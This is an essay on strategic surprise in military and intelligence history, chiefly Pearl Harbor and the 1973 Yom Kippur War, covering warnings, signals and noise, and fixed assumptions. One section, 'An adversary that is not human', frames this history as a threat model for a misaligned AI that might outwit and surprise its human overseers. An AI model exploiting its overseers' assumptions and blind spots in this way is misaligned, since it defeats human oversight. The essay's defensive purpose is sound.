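# Strategic surprise in military and intelligence history as a lesson for defense against AI

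## What strategic surprise is and why it is compared with AI

Strategic surprise is an attack or other development that finds a defender's leaders unprepared and overturns the assumptions behind their plans. Scholars have studied it since the early 1960s, chiefly through attacks on governments that had large intelligence services and good reason to be watchful: Japan's on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Egypt's and Syria's on Israel in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, al-Qaeda's on the United States on September 11, 2001, and Hamas's on Israel on October 7, 2023. In all four cases the attackers were people, no cleverer than their targets and often much weaker. That record now bears on the newer problem of how people should defend themselves against an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works against them and may be smarter than they are.

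### Whether, when, where and how

Much of the literature starts from the work of the American political scientist Richard Betts. By his definition, quoted in John-Michael Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, a government suffers strategic surprise if it fails to grasp "whether, when, where, or how" its adversary will attack. A government can answer some of these questions correctly and still get another wrong.

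By early 2022, American officials had repeatedly told the French and German governments that Russia might invade Ukraine. Both governments still doubted that it would, partly because they remembered the mistaken American intelligence on Iraqi weapons two decades earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how warnings succeed and fail, recounts that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to make a hard journey home overland.

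*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives examples for the other questions. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts in Vietnam detected a Communist buildup but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday, so its timing and scale surprised them. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 were a surprise of place, because American officials knew the weapons existed but had not thought Moscow would dare to put them within range of the continental United States. Surprise about method often needs no new invention. Small quadcopter drones were sold as a cheap way to take aerial photographs, and soldiers in Ukraine used them to spot targets for artillery and drop grenades.

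Surprise also comes in degrees. Arnold points out that the missiles in Cuba would have been a worse shock if they had been ready to fire before American intelligence found them, and worse still if the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had revealed them publicly first.

### What makes a surprise strategic

Betts defines strategic surprise by what the victim failed to grasp. The traditional definition, as Langan Riekhof and Lin give it, adds the consequences. A rival's action defies expectations, overturns long-held assumptions and forces the victim to change how it protects itself. Langan Riekhof and Lin require that the surprised party include someone responsible for overall policy, that the disruption be deep, and that the event call for a major response. They concede that this last condition makes the label "somewhat discretionary", since a government's own reaction determines whether an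 event counts.

Arnold rejects some writers' view that a strategic surprise requires an adversary who deliberately set out to surprise its victim. The revolutionaries who overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979 wanted to depose a ruler and had little interest in surprising the United States, but they removed the man on whom American policy in the Persian Gulf depended. Langan Riekhof and Lin define a *strategic technological surprise* as a development in or relating to technology that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They add that such a disruption can happen without anyone intending it.

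Scholars count different events as strategic surprise depending on how they define it. The historian Azar Gat confines the term to surprise at the very start of a war, and finds about a dozen attempts in the twentieth century, all of which succeeded. Avner Barnea, who debates Gat in *Strategic Surprise* (2025), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses a wider sense that includes revolutions and even peace offers. His examples can therefore include the fall of the Shah of Iran, which surprised one government but not Israel's. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, expected it a year ahead, and Israel stockpiled oil in time. Gat's count probably omits attacks that were called off because the defender noticed the preparations, since no war began and historians may never learn of the attempt.

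### Warning and intelligence failure

A warning is a judgment that an attack may be coming, delivered to someone who can act on it, so an analyst who correctly suspects an attack but tells no one has not given a warning.

Intelligence officers distinguish strategic from tactical warning, a difference that Jack Davis, a longtime CIA analyst, explained in *Strategic Warning* (2003). Strategic warning alerts leaders that a danger exists or has grown, well before there is evidence of any particular attack, so that they can decide how ready to be and what to spend. Tactical warning concerns the perpetrator, target, timing and means of a specific incident. Davis compares the government to a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can install lights, better locks and an alarm. The homeowner must be willing to pay for them without being sure that a burglar will ever come.

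The months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine included both kinds of warning, as Copple (2024) describes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. American and British intelligence services told their governments of a coming attack three months ahead, which was strategic warning. Russian forces then moved in mass toward the border, a middle stage that Copple categorizes separately as operational warning. On February 19, days before the first bombardment, the Russians set up field hospitals near the frontier, which was tactical warning. Few cases are so orderly. Copple describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning", meaning a signal of war that nobody could mistake. After more than ninety minutes, they were further from agreement than when they began.

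"Intelligence failure" is a looser term. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, the term seems to have no agreed definition despite all the case studies. Arnold reports that some scholars use it for a mismatch between what intelligence services estimated and what later information revealed. Gentry (2008), in *Intelligence Failure Reframed*, applies it to a whole state's failure to produce and use intelligence. This wider sense is more useful for planning a defense. It covers any failure to collect, understand, pass on or act on information that would have allowed a better response.

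Copple uses a chain of steps from the strategist Thomas Mahnken to show where such failures can occur. The defender's intelligence service either observes what the enemy does or misses it. Analysts then interpret the information rightly or wrongly and present their reading to decision-makers, who choose whether to act and may still do the wrong thing. Ikani sorts the problems in this process into analysis, communication and leaders' willingness to listen, and objects to calling the whole process a failure when only one part broke down. If analysts saw the threat and told the right people, but those people ignored them, reforming the analysts' methods would not fix the problem. Ikani also counts the American warning before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, although the invasion went ahead.

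### Surprise without ignorance

The central argument of *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982), a study of mid-twentieth-century wars, is that sudden attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, and seldom because intelligence services fail to give any. In 1941, Joseph Stalin had abundant warning that Germany intended to attack the Soviet Union, but he believed he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Germany invaded that June. In a 1978 article on why intelligence fails, Betts had already argued that intelligence failure cannot be separated from policy failure, because those in authority often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.

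Warnings can also fail for reasons other than disbelief. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that a warning may come too early to hold anyone's attention, lose out to a more pressing crisis, or concern something that leaders consider too unlikely to plan for. Sometimes people believe the warning completely, but their organization cannot change quickly enough. American forces in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, yet the Japanese pilots still found the American planes parked wingtip to wingtip. Arnold argues that nine hours was too short a time to change the garrison's operating procedures.

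In a recent example from AI itself, the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American policymakers in 2025 when it released its R1 model. They had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked. Langan Riekhof and Lin, who treat the episode as a strategic technological surprise, note that academic publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. Officials did not talk often enough with the people who were following it. Because secrecy had little to do with the surprise, collecting more secrets would have done little to prevent it.

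### Situational and fundamental surprise

In a study of the 1973 war, the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir drew a further distinction. In a *situational surprise*, the victim recognizes a danger but misjudges something about it, such as when or where a known enemy will attack. A *fundamental surprise* shows that the victim's whole picture of the threat was wrong.

Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, describe four ways Lanir distinguished situational from fundamental surprise. A situational surprise is compatible with what people believed about how things work, while a fundamental surprise refutes those beliefs. Nobody can specify what to watch for before a fundamental surprise. A defender who expects an attack could avert a situational surprise by learning its date, but news of something the defender had thought impossible would itself be the surprise. People learn easily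 from situational surprises and with difficulty from fundamental ones.

Wears and Webb use a computer failure at a large American hospital to show how both kinds of surprise can occur together. A network component broke, and the hospital lost nearly all its information technology for 67 hours. Managers took the event for a situational surprise, since equipment does break and the hospital had suffered a similar outage thirteen years before. But the system still would not restart after technicians replaced the faulty hardware. An abandoned project some years earlier had changed the permissions on its start-up files, and no one in the IT department knew. The technicians had thought they understood their system, and now they had to ask what else earlier contractors had left in it. Senior managers found the story of the broken part much easier to follow, and hardly anyone outside the IT department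 learned the more disturbing lesson.

Shmuel Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, discusses the distinction between situational and fundamental surprise in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* because it affects how a defender recovers. After a situational surprise, the defender already has analysts, linguists and sources focused on the enemy and can put them to work quickly. After a fundamental surprise, it may have to build this expertise from very little while the conflict continues. For example, Western services knew almost nothing about the religious hierarchy that took power in Iran in 1979, and they struggled to understand the new regime for years.

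Deciding whether a surprise is situational or fundamental takes considerable judgment. Bar classifies Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War as situational, September 11 as possibly fundamental, and October 7 as situational "in the guise of a fundamental surprise." Lanir, however, had used the Yom Kippur War as a model of fundamental surprise. Both readings are defensible, since Israeli officers knew that Egypt was an enemy but were badly mistaken about what it would dare to do. Bar's clearest technological example is the atomic bomb. Japan's leaders knew the science behind it but judged a bomb infeasible and did not expect the Americans to build and use one.

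### An adversary that is not human

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Developers largely train today's systems instead of writing a rule for each behavior, so a system can end up with aims that differ from the ones they wanted. A *superintelligence* is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and persuasion. A system could be either one without being the other, but a misaligned superintelligence would be the hardest problem for defenders.

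No system in public use was a superintelligence by that definition in late 2026. By then, AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a goal through many steps, could finish programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. Large teams of agents could work on a single problem, and they had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

The Hoover essay treats AI as both a technology that rivals may develop or apply in unexpected ways and a tool for imagining such surprises in advance. A misaligned system would instead be the attacker. The argument for applying the history of surprise to such a system starts from the fact that human attackers have repeatedly surprised defenders who were their equals in intelligence. They succeeded largely because of what the defenders took for granted, how the defenders' organizations handled information,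 and what their leaders were willing to believe or pay for. An adversary smarter than the defenders could exploit those weaknesses at least as well as human enemies have. People preparing to defend against such an adversary should therefore expect it to surprise them, and should not rely on a defense that works only if they foresee the attack.

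## Signals and noise: Pearl Harbor, 1941

On the morning of Sunday, December 7, 1941, planes from six Japanese aircraft carriers attacked the United States Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. More than 2,400 Americans died. Officials in Washington had expected war with Japan for weeks, and American codebreakers were reading the Japanese foreign ministry's most secret telegrams. A joint committee of Congress that investigated the attack in 1945 and 1946 asked why it had been possible despite "some of the finest intelligence available in our history."

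Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known answer in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She was a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked closely with the military. Her main source was the record of the congressional hearings, which fills 39 volumes, according to History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002). The Pentagon at first classified the manuscript, and according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), she was not allowed to read her own research for a time.

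In a later paper, *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter defined a *signal* as a clue that points to an adversary's action or to the intention behind it, and *noise* as the background of irrelevant or inconsistent signs that point the wrong way. She argued that in 1941 the American government had relevant signals about Japan's plans, but they were spread across several agencies and nobody put them together. Bureaucratic routine delayed some, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. Plenty of other evidence pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. She wrote that historians can easily pick out the signals because, like a reader who turns to the last page of a detective story first, they already know the outcome.

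### Who knew what

Codebreakers working on Japanese diplomatic traffic, under the cover name MAGIC, produced 50 to 75 translated messages a day. David Kahn (1991), in *Why Weren't We Warned?*, describes how officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, and a few senior commanders and planners, then took them back and burned them. This protected the source, but it prevented readers from keeping earlier messages to compare with new ones. The readers correctly concluded that negotiations were close to collapse. On November 5, for example, the Navy decrypted a telegram in which Tokyo told its ambassadors in Washington that it would make an "absolutely final proposal" if the talks stalled.

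Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, did not receive this traffic regularly. Both later complained that Washington had not kept them informed. Kahn doubts that regular access would have prevented the surprise. American forces in the Philippines had their own copy of the machine that deciphered the embassy telegrams, and the Japanese surprised them too.

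The Japanese sent most of the messages that mentioned Pearl Harbor in the lesser codes they used for their consulates. The Americans took about a week to solve, translate and distribute messages in these codes. On November 15, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report on the ships in harbor twice a week, at irregular times. The Navy solved that message on December 3. Another telegram told the consulate to divide the anchorage into smaller areas and say which ships lay in each. After the attack, this looked like a request for a bombing map. American officials at the time thought the Japanese were being thorough or wanted shorter telegrams. They had seen similar requests about the Panama Canal, San Francisco, San Diego and Seattle. Between August 1 and December 6, they intercepted 59 messages about ship movements in the Philippines and 20 about those in Hawaii.

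Officers in Hawaii had already described the attack quite accurately. On March 31, 1941, Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Army's air force there, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Navy's patrol planes, signed a *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action*, now usually called the Martin-Bellinger report. They noted that Japan had never declared war before starting one. They thought the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come by air from one or more carriers that had come within 300 miles. They wrote that a dawn raid had a high probability of complete surprise "in spite of any patrols we might be using."

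Martin and Bellinger also knew that daily patrols as far out to sea as possible in every direction would reduce the danger. They had too few planes and crews to keep this up for more than a very short time, so they ruled it out unless other intelligence showed that a raid was probable "within rather narrow time limits." Short and Kimmel had a good description of the attack, but their plan depended on someone else telling them roughly when it was coming.

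On November 27, the Navy Department sent Kimmel a dispatch to be considered "a war warning." The Navy expected an aggressive Japanese move within days. According to the dispatch text in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, the Navy judged from Japanese troop and ship movements that the target would be the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo. The forecast was rather good, since Japan struck the Philippines and the peninsula on the first day of the war and reached Borneo a week later. But an officer in Hawaii could reasonably read the dispatch as a warning about attacks elsewhere.

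Short received a similar warning from the Army and took the local danger to be sabotage, so he had his planes bunched together on the ground, where guards could watch them more easily. Dower and Hein (2010), in *The Failure of Imagination*, add that most of Short's ammunition was locked away and that Hickam Field, a major air base, had no antiaircraft guns. Army aircraft needed four hours' notice to fly. Kimmel left the fleet at anchor, except for the carriers, which happened to be at sea. The Army and Navy in Hawaii had already gone on alert in June, July and October, and no attack had followed.

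Naval intelligence officers in Washington and the Pacific were meanwhile losing track of the Japanese carriers. They tracked ships largely by radio signals, even when they could not read the messages. On November 26, an American listening station in the Philippines reported that the carriers were still in Japanese home waters. After that, nobody picked up their signals. On December 1, the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers had not left home waters. It had a precedent, since carrier signals had also disappeared in February and July 1941, when the ships were near Japan. In December the carriers were crossing the North Pacific in radio silence.

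The last signals came in the ninety minutes before the attack. Between 6:33 and 6:45 a.m., the destroyer *Ward* and a naval patrol plane sank a small submarine. The *Ward*'s report reached naval headquarters at 7:12, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. Kimmel later testified that he had received so many false reports of submarines that he decided to wait for confirmation. Shortly after 7:00, two Army privates at a radar station in northern Oahu detected a large formation of aircraft more than a hundred miles away. They telephoned the information center, where the lieutenant believed that American B-17 bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. Some B-17s were on their way, and they landed during the attack, which began at 7:55.

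### Schelling and the poverty of expectations

In his well-known foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by an alert government. He argued that American officials were so busy thinking through Japan's obvious moves that they did not prepare for the one Japan chose.

Schelling thought planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. An attack they have never considered seriously looks strange, so they think it unlikely and see no need to consider it seriously. He wrote that officials were in more danger from "a poverty of expectations" than from a lack of skill in reading signals. By that phrase he meant a routine obsession with a few dangers that were familiar rather than likely.

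Schelling also blamed American planners for forgetting "that a fine deterrent can make a superb target." Washington had moved the fleet from the West Coast to Hawaii in May 1940 to discourage Japan from advancing into Southeast Asia. Japanese planners decided to advance anyway, and they saw the fleet as a threat within reach. Schelling says they would have called off the raid if the fleet had not been there.

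The Martin-Bellinger report shows that two senior officers had thought about a carrier raid. By one count that Dower cites, officers at the Naval War College also tested the Navy's plan for war with Japan at least 127 times. The report doesn't refute Schelling, though, because commanders can know of a possibility and still give it no weight in their daily decisions. Kimmel came close to admitting this during the congressional hearings, when a lawyer for the committee asked him over lunch why he had left the fleet in port after the war warning. Kimmel replied, with a racial insult, that he had never thought the Japanese could pull off such an attack so far from Japan.

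In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for American intelligence officers, Northridge argues that this kind of contempt was the main reason for the surprise. Many Americans believed that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and had eyesight too poor for flying. Foreign observers of Japan's war in China had seen evidence to the contrary. According to Dower, the Americans misjudged Japanese torpedoes, sonar and fighter planes, and Japan built more than twice as many military aircraft each month as they estimated.

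Northridge also describes a university professor who predicted on December 5, using only newspapers, that Japan would probably attack that weekend and raid Hawaii to keep the Americans from reinforcing the Philippines. One correct forecast proves little unless we know how many other people made confident forecasts that turned out wrong. An official who heard the professor speak that Friday could not have known whether his forecast was one of the correct ones.

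### Why a good signal may change little

Some arithmetic helps to explain why sensible people can receive a good signal and do nothing. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In its simplest form, it says:

odds of attack after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A signal's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing it if an attack is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no attack is coming. Suppose an officer's *prior*, or starting estimate, is a 1 in 100 chance that the enemy will attack a certain base this week. The officer then receives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

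Suppose we expect ten attacks in 1,000 weeks. If the signal appears before eight of those attacks and also in 8% of the 990 quiet weeks, the officer will see it about 87 times, and about 79 of those will be false alarms.

A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability to about 50%, and a third to 91%, but only if the signals are independent, given what is really going on. Even to someone who already knows about the first signal, the second must be ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. If two offices report the same intercepted telegram, the probability should stay at 9% after the second report. If the second signal is partly a consequence of the first, and so only twice as likely under an attack once we know about the first, the probability rises to about 17%. An analyst who mistakes such signals for independent ones will count the same evidence twice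 and become far too confident.

The messages to the Honolulu consulate were probably correlated in this way. A Japanese naval staff that wanted detailed information on foreign fleets would have asked for both frequent reports and the position of each ship, whether or not it was planning a raid. An American analyst who had seen one request should not have been greatly alarmed by the other.

A signal can also be strong evidence that war is coming but almost no evidence of where it will start. On November 19, Tokyo told its diplomats that if relations with the United States were in danger, the shortwave news would include a false weather forecast, "east wind rain." Laurance Safford, a senior Navy codebreaker, later insisted that the Americans had heard this forecast on December 4 and that someone had removed the record. Hardly anyone supported him. As Kahn points out, even a genuine broadcast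 would only have confirmed that relations were strained. Officials who already expected war needed a signal that was more likely before an attack on Hawaii than before one on Manila, and the false forecast was equally likely before either.

The probability of an attack depends as much on the prior as on the signal. With a prior of 1 in 10, the signal in the example above gives a probability of 53%. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, it gives 0.1%. Schelling's poverty of expectations is harmful because it lowers the prior. Officers who have dismissed a kind of attack in advance can reason correctly about each new piece of evidence and still dismiss the attack.

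### What the carriers' silence meant

Even a small chance of losing a fleet may be worth acting on, so an analyst has to consider both the probability of an attack and the damage it would do. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a model that weighs the two and applied it to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. They asked what a methodical analyst could have inferred from the Japanese carriers' silence, which they compare to the dog whose failure to bark is a clue in a Sherlock Holmes story.

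Blum and Paté-Cornell's model divides the Pacific into triangles whose sides equal the distance a fleet could cover in a day. It starts the Japanese carriers in home waters on November 27 and moves them in half-day steps toward one of six possible targets. Blum and Paté-Cornell tried to base the starting probabilities on what American officers had written at the time. After the diplomatic breakdown and reports of new Japanese task forces, the model gave Manila Bay an 85.5% chance of being the carriers' next target and Oahu a 9.5% chance.

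They then estimated how likely the Americans were to hear nothing if the carriers were in a given place and at least one of the two listening stations was working. They put this at 80% in Japanese home waters and in the open ocean away from all the targets, 50% near most of the possible targets, and 20% near China or Japan's Pacific island territories, where they expected more radio traffic. So naval intelligence was right that silence was consistent with the carriers being at home, but it was equally consistent with their being on the long, empty route to Hawaii.

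If the carriers had been heading straight for Manila, they would soon have reached waters where the Americans would probably have heard them. So with each half day of silence, the estimated chance of an imminent attack fell a little for Manila and rose a little for Oahu. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the silence carried considerable information, which the Navy misread.

But the information was not enough to reveal the target. By December 6, the model's estimated probability of an attack on Oahu within the next seven days was still only 2.5%. Manila's initial probability was so much higher than Oahu's that it would have taken much more than ten days of silence for Oahu to become the likelier target.

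The model nevertheless produces an alert for Oahu on December 2, because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an unexpected raid there would be 100,000 times as harmful as an alert. Leaving timing aside, that assumption makes an alert worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1 in 100,000. They found no record of how American leaders weighed these harms, and they admit that their figures rest on their own "sense of history." A commander who had already been through three alerts that year might have considered another one much more harmful than they assumed. The December 2 date is therefore weak evidence that Kimmel should have known better. The more useful result is that an analyst can have good reason to warn about an attack that is not the most likely one.

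Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their method cannot detect wrong starting probabilities. It can only issue alerts about crises that someone has already imagined and put into the model. It also treats dependent sources as one, which avoids double counting but requires the analyst to know that they are connected. An analyst using this method in 1941 with the beliefs of the time would still have expected the attack to come at Manila.

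### Too much noise or too few signals

Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejects Wohlstetter's explanation altogether. She had written that the United States had the relevant material but failed to anticipate the attack because it also had too much irrelevant material. Kahn replies that "there were no true signals, no clear indications of the attack." The Japanese government never told its ambassadors in Washington, or any other diplomat or consular official, about the plan. It never sent the strike force a radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor. The Americans could not have found the plan in their decoded telegrams, however well they sorted them, because the telegrams did not contain it.

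The code that might have helped was the Japanese navy's main operational code, but by December 1941 the Americans could understand only 10 to 15 percent of each message, and even that ability came too late to be of use. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association notes that the Navy's Pacific stations mailed their intercepts in this code to Washington, which took up to two months. Kahn suggests that more listening posts, a spy high in the Japanese government or regular flights over Japan might have given the Americans a chance. None would have been easy to arrange, and he does not think they would have guaranteed success.

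Fred Parker, a retired intelligence analyst, studied Japanese naval messages that the Americans had intercepted before the attack but decoded only afterward. One showed that an oil tanker was waiting on what became the strike force's route home. Another read "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208", where 1208 meant December 8, the date of the attack by Tokyo time. Parker believes that these messages pointed clearly to Pearl Harbor. Kahn dismisses this as hindsight. But if Parker is right, his findings support Kahn's case more than Wohlstetter's, because noise could not have obscured messages that nobody had yet read.

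Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, also gives more weight to missing intelligence. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the Americans expected the Japanese fleet and defeated it. By then they could read more of the Japanese naval code, as the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains. The same navy did much better against the same enemy once it had precise information. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, though, because after Pearl Harbor American admirals hardly needed persuading that Japan would take risks. Dahl himself holds that good intelligence prevents surprise only when leaders are willing to act on it.

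Wohlstetter and Kahn partly disagree about what to call a signal. Kahn wants a clear indication of the attack, while Wohlstetter also counts clues that point toward it, such as the questions about ships in Pearl Harbor and the disappearance of the carriers. These clues were weak evidence about Hawaii in particular, and Kahn is probably right that nobody in Washington could have identified the target from them.

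His argument explains less of what happened in Hawaii. The commanders there had received a war warning and a report describing a carrier raid, yet on the morning of the attack they had planes that needed four hours' notice to fly. A sunken submarine and a large formation on radar were signals specifically about Oahu. The officers who received them had ordinary explanations ready, and Wohlstetter's account fits this evidence better.

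Better intelligence collection might have supplied the date of an attack, which Martin and Bellinger needed before they could send out full patrols, but Wohlstetter thought it unwise to depend on getting one. At the end of her book, she wrote that "No magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty," and concluded that plans have to work without it.

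## A fixed assumption and the cost of false alarms: the Yom Kippur War, 1973

At 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egyptian and Syrian forces attacked Israel across the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. They wanted back land that Israel had taken in the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel had the upper hand by the time of the ceasefire nineteen days later, but 2,656 Israelis had died. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, writes in Brookings' *Enigma* that Israel already knew the Egyptian army's units, weapons and plan of attack. Missing information therefore cannot explain this surprise, though it may explain Pearl Harbor.

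Israel depended heavily on warning, because reservists made up 80 percent of its army. Military intelligence was supposed to give at least two days' notice so that the reservists could reach the fronts. In 1972 it gave a written assurance that five or six days' notice was much more likely. When the attack came, some 450 soldiers in 16 small forts held the canal against five Egyptian infantry divisions.

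### The conception

The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, found that military intelligence had clung to an assumption known as "the conception." It had two parts. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force at its bases. Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

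The first condition came largely from one source, Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan offered his services to the Mossad around 1970 and later became a close aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. He handed over scores of secret documents and reported that Sadat would not fight without long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Cairo. Egypt could get both only from the Soviet Union.

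Marwan's report was good intelligence when he delivered it. It came from inside the Egyptian leadership, and it made military sense because Israeli pilots had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967. But Riedel describes how Israeli officers stretched a report about what Sadat was waiting for into a belief that no Arab state would attack for years because Israel was too strong.

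During 1972, Sadat stopped waiting and decided on a limited war, which he could fight without bombers. His army would cross the canal, hold a strip of Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and force negotiations over the rest. Marwan told the Mossad about the change after April 1973, according to Riedel, and the Scuds arrived in August anyway. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later said he had passed on news of the new strategy. General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it, and his analysts went on applying the old conditions.

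The second condition hurt Israel on the Golan. Under it, Syria's plans depended on Egypt's, so analysts could discount what they saw on one front because of what they believed about the other. They explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle on September 13, in which Syria lost 13 planes. Each explanation was plausible, but an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian scare had no particular reason to coincide, whereas a joint attack would produce both build-ups at once. The analysts seem to have given that coincidence little weight.

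### The alert of May 1973

Zeira had recently won a similar argument. In April 1973, Marwan sent the Mossad a code word for imminent war and said it would begin in mid-May. Zeira thought war very unlikely. Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, and General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, prepared for it anyway, in an alert called Blue-White, but no attack came.

Rabinovich recounts in *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) that Zeira gained a reputation as the one general who had stayed calm, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him afterward. But Zeira had been right for the wrong reasons. Sadat had intended to attack in May and postponed the war because the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, wanted time to absorb new Soviet tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. The Israelis treated Marwan's report as a false alarm, although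 the plan he reported was real.

The alert also had some lasting benefits. Reservists trained intensively that summer, and the army formed new armored units and bought ammunition and spare parts. Ben-Yishai, in *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory*, credits these preparations with getting reserve units to the fronts in October within hours instead of days.

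### The last two weeks

On September 25, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. Rabinovich reports that foreign intelligence sources had already given Israel 11 warnings of war that month. Hussein had just met Sadat and Assad in Cairo, and he had a source in the Syrian army. He told Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. When she asked whether Egypt would join them, he said, "I think they will cooperate."

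People still dispute how explicit this warning was. Hussein gave no date, and Riedel thinks Egypt and Syria may not have set one yet. It was strategic warning from an unusually good source. Zeira and his head of research, General Aryeh Shalev, dismissed it as vague and probably guesswork. Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, the Jordan specialist who had listened to the meeting through earphones, told Shalev that it meant war with both Egypt and Syria, but Shalev called him an alarmist.

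Dayan was worried enough to visit the Golan the next day and send tanks there. The reinforcements doubled Israel's armored strength on the heights, and Riedel believes they saved the position. Meir left for Europe and did not return until late on October 2.

Egypt began a large exercise along the canal on October 1. On October 3, Shalev told Meir and a few ministers that the risk of war was low and reminded them that his service had been right in May. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 during the spring scare, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Meir shook Shalev's hand and thanked him for calming her. She did not plan to convene the full cabinet until October 7.

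On October 5, Soviet transport planes began flying the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria. The evacuation was hard to explain as part of a military exercise. The Israelis also intercepted a telephone call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said that the Soviets were leaving because they expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Zeira's confidence began to waver, yet his service issued a 43-paragraph appraisal that still called war improbable.

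In the early hours of that day, Marwan had again used the code word for war. Zamir flew to London and met him late that night. According to transcripts released by the Mossad in 2023 and described in Middle East Eye's *Israel*, Marwan put the chance of war the next day at 99 percent. Zamir telephoned Israel at 3:40 a.m., and an hour later Zeira told the army to expect an attack at 6 p.m. Marwan had taken the 6 p.m. time from an older version of the plan. Egypt and Syria had since agreed on 2 p.m., so Israel had less than ten hours' notice but believed it had four hours more. Meir ordered a large mobilization that morning and refused to strike first.

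Marwan's loyalty is still disputed. The journalist Ronen Bergman concluded in 2025 that he was part of Egypt's deception, according to Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur War spy after Israeli report*. Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading historian of the war, argues in *A Question of Loyalty* that Marwan genuinely spied for Israel, and Riedel agrees. If Marwan was a double agent, he might have planted the conception deliberately. It seems more likely that he was a genuine spy whose accurate report went out of date, since he also reported when Sadat changed his mind.

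### The silent listening devices

Israeli leaders believed they had a safeguard in case the analysts were wrong. Israel had hidden listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection." They could pick up telephone and cable traffic and even conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Meir and Dayan were certain that the devices would alert them to an attack, according to a summary of Bar-Joseph's research in The Wilson Quarterly (2014). But a few months before the war, Egypt obtained one of the devices. To protect the others, officials restricted their use and gave Zeira sole authority to activate them.

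From June 1973, the devices ran for only a few hours every few weeks, as a maintenance test, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Zeira's head of collection, Menachem Digli, repeatedly asked to turn them on before the war, and Zeira refused each time, according to Agranat Commission papers described in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Zeira disputed this account. Other former officers say the devices operated briefly in the last days before the war and picked up nothing unusual.

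In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Bar-Joseph calls this confusion the missing link between what Israel knew and its failure to mobilize. Leaders who believed the devices were on took their silence as a sign that no attack was coming, but devices that were off would have been silent whether or not one was.

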